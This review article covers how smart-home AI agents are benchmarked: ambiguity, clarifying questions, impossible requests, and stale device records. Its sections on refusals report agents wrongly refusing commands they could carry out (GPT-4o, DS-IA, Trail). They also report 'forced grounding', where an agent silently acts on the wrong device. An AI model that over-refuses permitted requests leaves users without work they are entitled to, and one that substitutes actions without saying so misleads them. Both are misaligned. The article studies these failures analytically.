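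The severity of failures also matters. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review of the field, notes that most agent failures are harmless while a few are catastrophic. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their combined reliability score because an average would hide the serious damage done by an agent that behaves well 99% of the time. None of the three home benchmarks weights its headline score by severity, so wrongly unlocking a door lowers an agent's score no more than setting the wrong brightness.

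### How simulated homes differ from real ones

Simulated homes have consistent device names. HomeBench identifies the lamp in the living room as `living_room.light`, whereas a real owner may have called it "Table Glow", the name of a lamp that Gemini for Home used to miss. HomeBench acknowledges that its data is only in English and ignores differences between brands. GPT-3.5 wrote the instructions, which reflect its phrasing. A small Qwen model trained on them outscored GPT-4o in every category, but part of that gain may come from learning this phrasing.

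All three home benchmarks give the agent text, so none of them tests the microphone or the transcription. *SMH-Bench* comes closest, with written requests that contain filler words, imitation transcription errors and changes of mind such as "no, wait, the living-room sensor". A study of car control, *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026), shows how to include speech. The researchers spoke 30 commands into a laptop, transcribed them with OpenAI's Whisper and passed the text to four language models. But they compared the models' choices with those of a simple keyword program, so the test measured agreement with that program, not whether the car did the right thing.

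Simulated devices also respond every time. Rabanser and colleagues made tools fail at random with a probability of 20%, and most models coped well by retrying or finding another way. Those faults were mostly visible to the agent as error messages or timeouts, unlike the Wear OS fault, which produced false confirmations.

These omissions make benchmark scores higher than success rates in daily use, while the large share of difficult and impossible requests makes them lower, and the scores alone don't show which effect is larger. For simple commands, where the requests are realistic, the omissions probably matter more. If the agent chooses correctly 95.3% of the time, and transcription and delivery to the device each succeed 98% of the time, the whole chain succeeds 0.953 × 0.98 × 0.98 = 91.5% of the time. A household that gives 20 commands a day would then see 1.7 failures a day instead of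 about one. Even if the agent never chose wrongly, the household would still have a failure on most days.

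## Interpreting an ambiguous request and deciding whether to ask

Most simple commands in the benchmarks have one right answer, but people at home often leave out part of a request. They ask for "the light" in a house with nine lights, and the agent has to work out which one they mean by looking at the home, remembering earlier choices, guessing or asking. A *clarifying question* is a question about what the user meant, not a request for permission to take an action whose meaning is already clear.

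### What a request can leave open

| Request | What the agent has to work out |
|---|---|
| "Turn on the light" | Which device |
| "Make it a bit warmer" | How much |
| "Make it cozy in here" | Which goal, and which devices serve it |
| "Set up the bedroom the way I like it" | Whose preference |

If the agent switches the wrong lamp, the user notices at once and can correct it in a few words, but a thermostat set two degrees too high may go unnoticed for an hour. The last request is hard even for an agent with a good memory, because two people may share the bedroom and have different preferences.

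Many requests combine several of these gaps. *Sasha* (King, Yu and colleagues, 2023), a study of vague requests to smart homes, places requests on a scale from specific to vague. "Turn on the kitchen light at 8am" specifies the device, the action and the time. "Lighten up the kitchen in the morning" only hints at them, and "help me wake up" leaves all three to the agent.

AmbiK (Ivanova et al., 2025), a dataset of ambiguous kitchen tasks, sorts ambiguity into preference, common-sense and safety types, according to what resolves it. If someone asks a kitchen robot for tea and the cupboard holds both green and black, only that person knows which they want. If they ask for boiling water, common sense favours the kettle over the frying pan. If they want soup from the microwave and one of the two clean bowls is metal, safety rules out the metal bowl. A capable agent should need to ask only about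 the tea.

People also make requests to an assistant in the middle of conversations with each other. In a 2018 study, Porcheron and colleagues found families doing this, for example at dinner, in audio recordings from homes that had each used an Amazon Echo for a month. Everyone at the table may know which light is too bright, but the assistant receives only the words that follow its name.

Some remarks may not be requests. The project page for Sasha at the University of Texas at Austin lists "I think the popcorn is burning" and "This movie is pretty boring" as examples. An agent could respond to the first by switching on a fan, but the speaker may just be telling someone to go and look.

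### What people think of an agent's guesses

In *Get ready for a party*, King, Yu and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of how a language model fills such gaps. They gave an early ChatGPT model three simulated homes and three commands: "Turn on the light", "Get ready for a party" and "I am tired". They ran each of the nine combinations ten times, and three researchers rated every response as good or poor.

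The model handled the direct command well. For the party request, it did better in the home with televisions and a speaker than in the homes with only lights, where it turned on every light, including the one in the bedroom. It responded poorly to "I am tired" in all three homes, nearly always turning on all the lights. When the researchers changed the command to "I am tired and I want to sleep", it turned on only the bedside lamp. With "I am tired and I need to work", it turned on the living room lights.

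A few extra words from the user were therefore enough, and a question could have prompted the user to supply them. King and colleagues point out that the model never asked. But their prompt told it to change the devices "as appropriate" and reply in a data format, which gave it no obvious way to ask. The test shows that this model guessed badly, but not whether it would have asked if the prompt had offered that option.

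In the same team's Sasha study, ordinary users rated such guesses. The researchers wrote 40 vague commands, such as "help me lower my power bill", and had GPT-4 plan a response to each in three simulated homes. Twenty people, spread fairly evenly across age groups from 18 to over 65, each rated 30 of the 120 plans and gave a written reason for each rating. Every plan received five ratings.

People consistently liked 47% of the plans, consistently disliked 13%, and disagreed about the other 40%. One of the disputed plans was for a home where GPT-4 could control only the lights. When asked to "let the guest in", it turned on the entrance light at 60% brightness. One participant was satisfied because the model had used the most helpful device available. Another was very unsatisfied and wanted the assistant to admit that it couldn't open the door.

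Participants also disagreed about "turn off the thermostat when I don't need it". GPT-4 planned to switch it off whenever the living room was at a comfortable temperature. One person thought the plan captured "need it" perfectly, but another pointed out that they might not need heating because they were out.

A better model could improve the plans that everyone disliked, but no single thermostat plan could please everyone, because the participants wanted different things. The agent needs information about the particular user to handle requests like this one. The participants rated written descriptions of plans, and people might judge a plan more harshly if it had just changed their own living room.

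### What the home can settle

Sometimes the device states leave only one sensible reading. In the four-device home from the first section, the living room light is off and the balcony light is on. "Turn on the light" must mean the living room light, and "turn off the light" the balcony light. "Dim the light" probably means the balcony light too, though the user could want the living room light on at a low level.

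*Proactive Rejection and Grounded Execution* (Jin, Ni and colleagues, 2026) presents a system called DS-IA. A language model compares the whole request with a snapshot of the home before it writes any commands, and a separate program then checks those commands. In one of the paper's examples, a bedroom has two lamps, one on and one off, and the user says "Turn on the lamp". The system should switch on the one that is off without asking. If both lamps are off, it should ask which one the user means.

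This kind of inference depends on an accurate record. Suppose the living room light is on, but the agent's record has it as off. Someone on the sofa says "turn off the light", and the agent turns off the balcony light because that is the only light recorded as on. An agent that assumed people usually mean the room they are in would have got this right. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their system needs an up-to-date snapshot.

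Checking the state of the home may help an agent interpret an ambiguous request. The 150 ambiguous tasks in *SMH-Bench* include complaints such as "The room is too dark", plans such as "I am going to rest for a while", and requests with a missing detail, such as "Use the oven to heat up my lunch", which doesn't give a cooking time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 61.3% of these tasks when it had to give a single answer, and 91.3% when it could query devices and act step by step.

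The required format is one likely cause of the gain. For a single answer, the model had to label its reply as a question or an action and write it in a strict data format. Over the whole benchmark, 58 of Claude Sonnet 4.6's errors in this setting were failed requests or output that the test software couldn't read. Access to information can't explain the gain, because the single-answer prompt already contained every device's state.

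Tools also helped more in medium-sized homes than in the smallest ones. In the smallest homes, the model's score on ambiguous tasks rose from 76.0% to 93.3% with tools. In medium-sized homes, which average 35 devices, it rose from 44.4% to 86.7%. Ambiguities may have been easier to spot when the model looked up a few relevant devices than when it read a description of everything at once.

### What earlier choices can settle

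A user's earlier choices may show what they mean by "cozy", which device states can't. *AdaHome* (Lim, Li and Stein, 2026) describes an assistant for small local models that learns from these choices. When a request depends on taste, the assistant proposes a plan and the user approves or corrects it. The paper calls this step confirmation, but it also serves as a clarifying question because it settles what the user meant. The assistant stores the outcome and should need to ask less often as its record grows.

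For a new request, AdaHome retrieves up to ten similar past requests and gives each a weight

w = S³ · e^(−0.1·t)

where S measures how similar the two requests are in meaning, with 1 as the maximum, and t is the number of days since the earlier one. The estimated probability that the user wants a device on is the total weight of the past requests that ended with it on, divided by the total weight of all of them.

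Suppose someone says "movie night" on five consecutive evenings. They want the living room light off the first four times, but want it on the fifth time because a friend is visiting. When they say it again the next evening, the exception is one day old and has a weight of e^(−0.1) = 0.90, while the four earlier requests have a combined weight of 2.84. If all five are equally similar to the new request, the probability of wanting the light on is 0.90/(0.90 + 2.84) = 24%, so the light stays off.

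If they watch a film only once a week, the exception is seven days old and weighs 0.50, while the earlier evenings are 14 to 35 days old and add up to 0.46. The probability that they want the light on is then 52%, so an assistant that switches on anything above 50% would turn on the light because of a single visit. The rate of forgetting that suits a daily habit is therefore too fast for a weekly one.

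Lim and colleagues tested this memory on 30 invented sequences of eight requests each. When the preference stayed the same, AdaHome reproduced it 87.5% of the time, compared with 52.5% for a system that pasted retrieved preferences into the model's prompt. After a temporary change, AdaHome returned to the old preference in 80% of cases, and the comparison system did so in 10%. No real household took part. AdaHome also learns only whether devices should be on or off, so it can't learn how much warmer someone means by "a bit warmer".

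The same paper shows that scoring a guess by whether it seems reasonable can be misleading. In a separate test, AdaHome responded to 30 ambiguous commands without any memory, and a second language model judged 88.9% of its responses appropriate. But in the test with repeated requests, AdaHome without memory reproduced the user's stable preference only 7.5% of the time. The two tests differ in other ways, but a plan can suit the words "movie night" without being what a particular user wants.

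### Guessing too much and asking too much

An agent can fail by acting when it should have asked or by asking unnecessarily. *SMH-Bench* counted both mistakes across all its tasks when models had to give a single answer.

| Model | Asked when it should have acted | Acted when it should have asked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33 | 32 |
| GPT-5.4 | 60 | 25 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 85 | 26 |

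All four models had the same instructions to act if a request had only one possible reading, and to ask if it had several reasonable ones or lacked something important. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still leaned towards guessing, while GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 leaned towards asking. A household that switched models could find that its assistant asked noticeably more questions or guessed noticeably more often, even if the overall success rate barely changed.

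Jin and colleagues studied the same trade-off by comparing DS-IA with SAGE, an agent that Rivkin and colleagues introduced in 2023. SAGE has a tool for asking the user questions. Jin and colleagues ran both systems with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on the 50 tasks written for SAGE. They divided the tasks into clear ones, which an agent should complete without asking, and ambiguous ones, which it should ask about.

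| | SAGE | DS-IA |
|---|---|---|
| Clear tasks completed without a question | 42.9% | 71.4% |
| Ambiguous tasks on which the agent asked correctly | 75% | 75% |

DS-IA completed far more of the clear tasks and did no worse on the ambiguous ones, which suggests that it did not simply trade one mistake for the other. But the test had only 50 tasks, and the percentages fit only two splits, either 42 clear and 8 ambiguous tasks or 14 clear and 36 ambiguous. In the first split, the equal scores of 75% on ambiguous tasks mean six tasks out of eight. In the second, DS-IA's advantage on clear tasks is just four tasks.

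On tasks that required choosing a device, SAGE scored 46.15% and DS-IA 69.44%, but the two systems may not have attempted the same set, because no single number of tasks up to 50 can produce both percentages. Jin and colleagues also treat SAGE's failures on clear tasks as needless questions, although they mention that SAGE sometimes produced badly formatted output or kept calling tools without stopping.

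GPT-4.1 scored 44% on SimuHome's 50 hinted requests, such as a remark that the kitchen feels dry. Seo and colleagues then encouraged it to ask the user whenever it was uncertain, with a second model playing the user and answering. It succeeded on 25 requests (50%). In a separate experiment, the simulated user told the agent when it had failed and asked it to try again, and it succeeded on 27 (54%).

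The agent used the question tool in only 10 of the 28 cases that had failed. Seo and colleagues conclude that the model did not recognise when a situation was ambiguous. But the small gain may have a simpler explanation, because their own analysis of the original 28 failures found that GPT-4.1 had misunderstood the user's aim in only 3. In 20 it had made a mistake operating the devices, such as skipping a required step, which no answer from the user would have prevented. Giving the lights time to finish fading had helped more than either kind of conversation.

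A good question helps only if the agent can act on the answer. In one *SMH-Bench* task, the user explained that the reception room should feel warm and welcoming, with changes to the lights, air conditioning and music. The agent used so many of its ten allowed tool calls to inspect devices that it adjusted only one light and never reached the air conditioning or music.

### When a question is worth asking

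A question costs the user time and attention, and a wrong action costs them whatever it takes to put right. Let p be the probability that the agent's best guess is wrong, C the cost of acting on a wrong guess, and q the cost of a question. If the agent acts at once, the expected cost is p × C. If it asks and the answer settles the matter, the cost is q. It should therefore ask when

p × C > q, or equivalently when p > q/C.

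Suppose two lamps in the living room are off, the user says "turn on the lamp", and each lamp is equally likely to be the one they mean. Asking which one and getting an answer takes five seconds of the user's time. Correcting a wrong guess takes eight seconds, so guessing takes an average of 0.5 × 8 = 4 seconds. That is less than asking takes, so the agent should guess.

Now suppose one of the possible lamps is in a room where a baby is asleep. Turning it on would take up 20 minutes, or 1,200 seconds, of the parents' time. Even if the agent is 90% sure that the user means the other lamp, the expected time lost by acting is 0.1 × 1,200 = 120 seconds, so it should ask.

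A mistake with a lock is even more serious. Suppose someone says "unlock the door" in a house with a front door and a back door, and the agent is 98% sure they mean the front. If it unlocks the wrong door, nobody may notice until morning. If the household would give up two hours, or 7,200 seconds, to avoid that, the expected loss from acting without asking is 0.02 × 7,200 = 144 seconds, nearly thirty times the time lost by asking.

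For this lock, the agent should act without asking only if its chance of being wrong is below 5/7,200, or about 0.07%. By the estimate in the previous section, a developer would need about 4,300 error-free trials to show that an agent is that accurate. In practice, the agent should ask whenever more than one lock fits the request.

"Lock the door" is easier to handle, because the agent can often lock both doors instead of choosing one. This satisfies either reading and does little harm, unless somebody is outside without a key. The same approach works for some vague complaints, when one modest change would suit every likely meaning.

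Asking a question doesn't always prevent a wrong action, since the software may transcribe the answer incorrectly or the agent may act on it wrongly. If r is the chance of a wrong action after asking, a question is worthwhile when (p − r) × C > q. This fits the small gain from asking in SimuHome, where most errors came from operating the devices, so p and r were nearly the same.

The rule also conflicts with how the benchmarks score agents. Jin and colleagues require a question when both lamps are off, even though a wrong guess may inconvenience the user very little. In *SMH-Bench*, the expected response to "The living room is a little hot" is to ask whether the user wants the fan or the air conditioner. Many people would be happy with either and would rather not be asked.

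Which model is preferable can depend on how serious a mistake is. In the *SMH-Bench* counts, GPT-5.4 asked 46 more needless questions than Claude Sonnet 4.6 but made 21 fewer wrong guesses. If those were the only differences, GPT-5.4 would be the better choice when a wrong guess is more than 46/21 ≈ 2.2 times as bad as a needless question. If a question takes up five seconds of the user's time, a wrong guess would have to be worse than losing about 11 seconds. GPT-5.4 would therefore suit a home with locks and heaters, where mistakes matter more, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 would suit a home that has only lamps.

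These downsides are also hard to measure. A question through a loudspeaker at midnight is much more disruptive than a question at noon, and the tenth question of the day is more irritating than the first. A household could set rough levels for each kind of device, which would be enough for an agent to treat locks differently from lamps.

### Setting the threshold from data

The rule needs a value for p, and a language model's own estimate may be wrong. A model that gives options a probability of 90% might be right only 70% of the time. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren et al., 2023) addresses this with conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets a threshold from a model's past performance.

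The model first turns a request into a list of possible actions and gives each a probability. The researchers do this for a set of practice requests whose right answers they know. For each one they calculate a score

s = 1 − (probability that the model gave to the right action),

so a high score means that the model was confident in something else. Suppose there are 99 practice requests, and the developer wants the right action to be among the options the agent considers at least 90% of the time. The developer arranges the scores from lowest to highest and takes number (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. If that score is 0.75, the agent keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − 0.75 = 0.25.

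The agent then acts if only one option passes the threshold and otherwise asks the user. If the model assigns probabilities of 0.60 to the reading lamp, 0.30 to the floor lamp and 0.10 to the ceiling light, two options pass, so the agent asks which lamp the user wants. If the probabilities are 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, only the reading lamp passes, so the agent turns it on without asking.

The method works even if the model's probabilities are badly off. If a new request comes from the same source as the practice requests, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions among their scores. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being no higher than the 90th practice score, in which case the right action passes the threshold. Poor calibration lowers the threshold, so the agent asks more questions, but the 90% figure still holds.

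That figure is an average over all requests, including those on which the agent asks. Suppose the agent acts without asking on 50 of 100 requests, and the right action is missing from its options on 10 of the 100. If all 10 are among the 50, it acts wrongly on 20% of the requests it handles alone. The basic method also treats every mistake alike, so a developer who wants the agent to be more careful with locks has to set a stricter target for them, using practice requests about locks.

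Jin and colleagues object that a model can have high confidence in what a request means without knowing the current state of the home. For example, it can be highly confident about which lamp the words describe while its record of that lamp is hours out of date. The practice requests may also come from homes with different rooms, devices and habits, in which case the 90% guarantee doesn't carry over to the home where the agent now works.

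The objection is reasonable, but Jin and colleagues did not test Ren's method against their own system. A developer could partly answer the objection by including the current device states in the prompt and collecting practice requests from similar homes. The probabilities would still compare only the options on the list. The model may give "study lamp" a probability of 0.95 even if the study has no lamp, and an agent that relies on that number will try to switch the lamp on without asking.

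## Checking that the home can carry out the command

An agent can understand a request and still be unable to carry it out in a particular home. The requested room may not exist, the device may be missing from it, or the device may lack the function or reject the value. The agent should then abstain, which means changing nothing and telling the user why.

### Forced grounding

Jin and colleagues describe a logged test with the request "Set the intensity of the dehumidifiers to 0 in the store room". The simulated home had no dehumidifier in a store room, and apparently no store room. SAGE, the agent they compared with their own system, responded with `study_room.dehumidifiers.set_intensity(0)`, which set the dehumidifier in the study to 0 instead.

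This is *forced grounding*, in which an agent carries out an impossible request on the nearest device that exists. In a real home, the study could become damp, and the user would have no reason to check it.

Masood and colleagues saw the same behaviour when they told three small Qwen models to "turn on the bedroom AC" in the four-device home, which has no bedroom. The two smaller models set the living room thermostat instead, one to 24 °C and the other to 26 °C. The largest wrote `bedroom.AC.on()`, a command for a device that does not exist. This error does less harm because nothing in the home can respond to the command.

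Models can also replace an impossible value with one the device accepts. When asked to set the balcony light to 150%, the largest model set it to 100%. All three models were prompted to write only commands, so they had no way to refuse. These examples therefore don't show how well the models recognise an impossible request.

Forced grounding is a particular risk when a similar device is close by. *OmniSmartHome* (Jung, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) pairs spoken requests with pictures and sound from the room where the speaker is. In one scene, a boy who is in another room asks for lower humidity in his own room, which has no device that can do this. To pass the test, the agent has to recognise that the request is impossible and give the reason, rather than act on a device in the room it can see.

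### How often models refuse

HomeBench (2025) provides a baseline. Li and colleagues made its impossible requests plausible by using devices that a room could have had. For example, each simulated living room has either an air conditioner or both a heater and a fan, and their program wrote requests for whichever it had left out. Other requests are for a function that a device that is present lacks. The correct response to an impossible request is the marker `error_input`, and a request with several parts needs one marker for each impossible part.

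The table gives exact-match scores for prompts with four worked examples. The number in each Qwen model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

| Model | Possible single commands | Impossible single commands | Mixed requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 83.8% | 88.4% | 38.5% |
| GPT-4o | 74.3% | 87.1% | 23.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 82.3% | 35.8% | 3.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 77.2% | 69.3% | 5.4% |
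| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.0% | 14.1% | 0.5% |

A model that carries out possible commands well may still be poor at refusing impossible ones. Qwen2.5-72B carried out possible commands almost as well as o3-mini but refused barely a third of the impossible ones, about half as many as the smaller Qwen2.5-32B did.

The first two columns should be read together, because a program that refused every command would score 0% in one and 100% in the other. Models do refuse commands they could carry out. GPT-4o, for example, refused to set the bedroom light to 50% because the light was off. Errors of this kind made up 28% of the GPT-4o errors that Li and colleagues analysed.

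The worked examples made a large difference. The instructions already told every model to write `error_input` for a missing device, but without examples Qwen2.5-32B did so for only 14% of the impossible single commands. The models seem to have learned more from an example of a refusal than from the rule.

The study's score of 0% for GPT-4o without examples on requests in which every part was impossible is probably too harsh. The model's F1 on these requests was 55%. They have 2.3 parts on average, so a model that refused each request once, instead of once per part, would have a precision of 100% and a recall of 1/2.3 = 43%, which gives an F1 of 61%. GPT-4o may therefore have often refused the whole request once, which would satisfy most users.

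Newer models seem somewhat better. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) reports a top F1 score of 89.9% on HomeBench's multi-device tasks, from xAI's Grok 4.1 with an improved prompt. The best model of 2025 reached 85.6% on mixed requests, though the two sets of tasks may differ. If each operation independently had an 89.9% chance of being right, Grok 4.1 would complete a request with 6.2 operations 0.899^6.2 = 52% of the time. Letting the models work in rounds raised Grok 4.1's score slightly compared with its basic prompt, but lowered the scores of the other five models.

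The high scores on *SMH-Bench* don't settle how well current models refuse, because none of its seven categories consists of impossible requests.

### Checking the room, the device and the capability

DS-IA, introduced in the previous section, is also meant to catch impossible requests. Jin and colleagues give the example of a user who wants three things at once: the reading lamp in the bedroom on, the dehumidifier in the kitchen at 50%, and the front door locked. The kitchen has an oven and a fridge but no dehumidifier.

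In the first stage, the language model labels the request possible, impossible or mixed. If the whole request is impossible, the system stops. This one is mixed, so the model goes on to draft three commands, using its notes from the first stage. A separate program then checks each command in order:

1. Does the room exist?
2. Is the device in that room?
3. Does the device support the operation?

The dehumidifier command fails the second check, so the program replaces it with an error marker. The lamp comes on, the door locks, and the user learns that the home has no kitchen dehumidifier.

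These checks compare the command only with the home, so a command that doesn't match the request can still pass. The command that changed the study's dehumidifier would pass all three, because the room, the device and the operation all exist. The program catches invented devices, but the language model has to catch forced grounding. As Jin and colleagues define them, the checks also don't cover the value, so a command to set a light to 150% would pass.

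They tested DS-IA on HomeBench with Qwen2.5-7B, and the table gives their exact-match scores.

| Type of request | Model alone | SAGE | DS-IA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible, single | 67.0% | 48.6% | 50.4% |
| Impossible, single | 14.1% | 29.8% | 87.0% |
| Possible, several devices | 37.6% | 9.1% | 50.0% |
| Impossible, several devices | 0% | 0% | 38.5% |
| Mixed | 0.5% | 1.8% | 24.5% |

DS-IA refuses far more impossible requests than the model alone, and brings a small model up to GPT-4o's level on single impossible requests. But accuracy on single commands the home can carry out falls from 67% to 50%, so DS-IA loses about a quarter of the successes on the requests people make most often. Jin and colleagues understate this when they call it a "slight recall loss on simple tasks".

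Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on s, the share of single requests that are impossible. The model alone gets 67.0(1 − s) + 14.1s percent right, and DS-IA gets 50.4(1 − s) + 87.0s percent, so DS-IA is right more often only when s exceeds 0.19. If one request in twenty were impossible, the model alone would succeed 64% of the time and DS-IA 52%. DS-IA could still be preferable in that case if wrong actions do much more harm than needless refusals, as they would with locks and heaters.

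Parts of the comparison are doubtful. The scores for the model alone match those that Li and colleagues published to the second decimal place, so Jin and colleagues probably copied them instead of running the model again under their own conditions. Jin and colleagues also give SAGE an overall score of 1.77% and explain at length why it is so low, but SAGE's scores in the table average about 29% when weighted by HomeBench's mix of requests. SAGE's score on mixed requests is 1.77%, and it seems to have been entered in the overall column by mistake.

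Jin and colleagues also ran 1,000 tasks without the first stage. The system still refused 83.3% of the impossible single commands, compared with 88.7% with both stages. The first stage therefore adds only about five percentage points, but it requires an extra model call for every request and nearly doubles the amount of text processed.

If the reduced version kept the three checks, as its description implies, they account for most of the improvement over the model alone. In that case, the model had mostly been issuing commands for devices that didn't exist, because commands for existing devices would have passed the checks.

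Jin and colleagues don't report how accurate the reduced version was on possible commands. If the registry is correct, the checks can't reject a correct command, since it names a real room, device and operation. The 17 points that DS-IA lost probably come from the first stage wrongly rejecting requests, or from differences in how the two tests were run. The checks alone might refuse most impossible commands and lose almost nothing on possible ones.

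### Choosing a command from the registry

Trail, which Masood and colleagues published in November 2026, uses a *decision model*, a language model that gives a probability to each answer on a fixed list. The model never writes a command, so it cannot invent a device. They trained the model, which has about four billion parameters, on 100,000 separate choices drawn from HomeBench.

Trail first splits a request into single commands. For each one, it asks the model which room the user means, then which device in that room, and then which operation on that device. The options come from the home's registry, and each list also includes "none". Trail then multiplies the probabilities of its three choices:

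c = p(room) × p(device, given the room) × p(operation, given both)

If c is below 0.27, Trail refuses. Otherwise it fills in the value, either by reading a number from the request or by calculating it from the device state, so "2 degrees cooler" at 21 °C becomes 19 °C. It also refuses if the value is outside the device's range.

Trail always follows the most probable real option, even if "none" scored higher, and keeps that option's low probability in the product. It therefore decides whether to refuse only after all three choices.

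The table works through two requests in the four-device home, with invented probabilities.

| Step | "Dim the living room light to 40%" | "Turn off the light" |
|---|---|---|
| Room | living room 0.97 | living room 0.26, balcony 0.24, front door 0.01, none 0.49 |
| Device | light 0.98 | light 0.95 |
| Operation | set brightness 0.96 | turn off 0.97 |
| Product c | 0.91 | 0.24 |
| Result | sets brightness to 40 | refuses |

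Trail refused when Masood and colleagues told it to "turn off the light", and they count that as correct because the home has two lights. But only the balcony light was on, so the device states could have shown which light the user meant. When the states don't make that clear, asking the user would be more helpful than refusing.

In this example, Trail refuses only because the model gives "none" a probability of almost one half. If "none" got 0.05 instead and each of the two rooms got 0.47, the product would be 0.47 × 0.95 × 0.97 = 0.43, and Trail would turn off one of the lights even though both rooms are equally likely. With three equally likely rooms, the product would still be about 0.31, which is enough to pass.

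A threshold of 0.27 is very low for a system that controls physical devices. A command passes even if the model is only 65% sure of each of three choices, since 0.65³ ≈ 0.275. If the probabilities are accurate, commands just above the threshold will be wrong nearly three times in four.

Masood and colleagues set the threshold using a separate set of requests, and their scoring method may explain why it is so low. Under exact match, a wrong action scores zero, and so does refusing a request the home can carry out. If the home can probably carry out the request, a 30% chance of being right is therefore worth taking. A household would judge that risk differently if the command might unlock a door. Trail uses the same threshold for every device, but a developer could require 0.99 for locks and accept more refusals there.

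### Familiar and unfamiliar homes

Masood and colleagues compared Trail with a model of the same size that they had *fine-tuned*, or trained further, to write commands. They used two sets of requests. The first contains HomeBench requests, mostly reworded by GPT-5 to sound like everyday speech. The second has about 2,000 requests in nine categories, and each category changes the home, its description or the wording.

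| Test | Trail | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar homes | 86.2% | 89.7% |
| Changed homes or wording, all nine categories | 85.3% | 69.8% |
| Missing information about a device | 88.5% | 24.5% |
| Result depends on the device state | 99.5% | 47.0% |
| Renamed commands | 91.5% | 60.0% |
| New homes | 68.5% | 67.0% |
| Unseen capabilities | 67.0% | 62.0% |

On familiar homes, the fine-tuned model is slightly better. When something changes, it makes about twice as many errors as Trail.

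Nearly all of Trail's advantage over the fine-tuned model comes from three of the nine categories. The fine-tuned model usually acts even when the registry doesn't show that a device can do what the user wants, while Trail usually refuses. Trail also calculates with ordinary program code, which explains its near-perfect score on changes such as "20% dimmer". And because it chooses from a list, it can handle an operation named `set_level` instead of `set_brightness`. Across the other six categories, Trail averages 82% and the fine-tuned model 81%.

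Developers could give some of these advantages to a model that writes commands, for example by having a program do the arithmetic. The comparison therefore doesn't show that choosing from a list is better in every respect.

Both systems fail on about a third of the requests in new homes. GPT-5 designed these 20 homes with unfamiliar rooms, such as a nursery or a pantry, and often with several devices of the same type in one room. Each home also has at least three device types that HomeBench lacks. A new arrangement of familiar devices does not lower Trail's accuracy. When Masood and colleagues retrained Trail without 20 of the HomeBench homes, it scored 86.0% on those homes, compared with 85.9% after training on all of them.

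HomeBench's 15 device types include lights, curtains and a garage door, but no lock or oven. Trail therefore had no training examples for some of the devices where mistakes are most dangerous. Its other weak category, unseen capabilities, covers devices that lack the requested operation, have a new one, or come with no description of what they can do. Software updates could create the same situation in a familiar home.

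Trail also does worse when people speak less directly. On familiar homes, it got 99.4% of the original HomeBench requests right but 70.3% of those that mention just a goal, such as "It is too bright in the kitchen". The fine-tuned model's accuracy fell from 99.8% to 77.1%.

These scores count correct refusals as successes, and about 43% of the requests for familiar homes are single commands that the home can't carry out. A program that refused everything would therefore score at least about 40%, not far below the 49.5% that the same small model achieved without fine-tuning. Masood and colleagues don't report possible and impossible requests separately, so we can't tell how often Trail refuses a command it could have carried out. They also compared it only with small models, not with the much larger ones that run on companies' servers.

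### Valid commands that are still wrong

Every check in this section can approve a command that the user didn't want. When told "good night, secure the front door", the largest of the three Qwen models wrote an unlock command before the lock command, although the door was already locked. Both commands name a real device and an operation it supports, so DS-IA's program would approve them.

If both commands succeed, the door is unlocked only briefly. But suppose each command has an independent 1% chance of failing. Then about 1% of the time (0.99 × 0.01), the unlock command succeeds and the lock command fails. A household that said good night this way every evening would sleep with the front door unlocked three or four nights a year.

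Trail handled that request correctly, but it responded to "make it a bit warmer" by raising the thermostat from 21 °C to 26 °C. The new setting was within the thermostat's range of 16 to 30 °C, so no check rejected it. The error may come from the way Trail picks a value when the user gives none. It first chooses from a few widely spaced numbers, which may have included nothing close to 22, and then considers only values near its choice.

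An agent that chooses the right device can still fail to carry out the command. In the tests by Jung and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro achieved the user's goal in 84% of the cases where it had identified the right device. In *SMH-Bench*, whose simulator rejects any operation or value that a device doesn't accept, the same model still failed 6% of single commands when working with tools.

A command can also be valid and have no effect. In some of the impossible requests that Seo and colleagues wrote for SimuHome, the user asks for a cooler room when the air conditioner is already at its maximum. The registry lists the air conditioner and its cooling function, so checking the command against it won't reveal the problem. The agent has to know the air conditioner's current state to answer the user truthfully.

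## Keeping track of device states and scheduled actions

An agent acts on a record of the home, such as a stored copy of the device states or the results of its earlier tool calls. Because the home keeps changing after the agent makes that record, the agent can understand a request, choose a valid command and still do the wrong thing.

### How the record goes wrong

In the four-device home, the thermostat starts at 21 °C. Suppose someone turns it up to 23 °C by hand and the agent's record isn't updated. When another person says "make it two degrees cooler", the agent calculates 21 − 2 = 19 and sets the thermostat to 19 °C, four degrees below its real setting. "Set the heating to 21" would have worked, because a command with a fixed value doesn't depend on the old one.

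Trail handles relative commands like this one almost perfectly, but Masood and colleagues gave it an accurate record of every test home. Its score doesn't show whether it would detect a change someone made by hand.

Even a fresh reading can be out of date by the time the agent uses it. Suppose the agent reads a thermostat setting of 21 °C, someone else changes it to 23 °C ten seconds later, and the agent then sets it to 19 °C. Programmers call this a lost update, because the agent overwrites the other person's change without knowing about it. The Matter standard partly solves this with a thermostat command called SetpointRaiseLower, which lets the agent send only "down by two degrees" and has the thermostat subtract that from its current setting. But if the software sends the command twice, the setting falls by four degrees.

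Agents can also misinterpret repeated requests when a device's effects are slow. In SimuHome's temperature model, an unheated room that would eventually settle at 15 °C takes about 34 minutes to cool from 21 °C to 19 °C, and is still at 20.3 °C after ten minutes. A user who asked for two degrees cooler may think nothing happened and ask again, and an agent that takes the words literally will lower the thermostat another two degrees, to 17 °C. To respond sensibly, the agent has to know the thermostat's setting, the room's temperature and its own recent command.

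An accurate record of every device's current state can still leave out upcoming changes. A *standing rule* is an automation that acts later or repeatedly when a time or condition is met. Suppose one turns off the balcony light at 23:00, and at 22:50 someone says "leave the balcony light on tonight". The light is on, so the agent replies that there is nothing to do, and ten minutes later the light goes off. The agent needed to check the scheduled actions as well as the light's current state. SimuHome gives agents a separate tool for this, but they have to think to use it.

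### Larger homes

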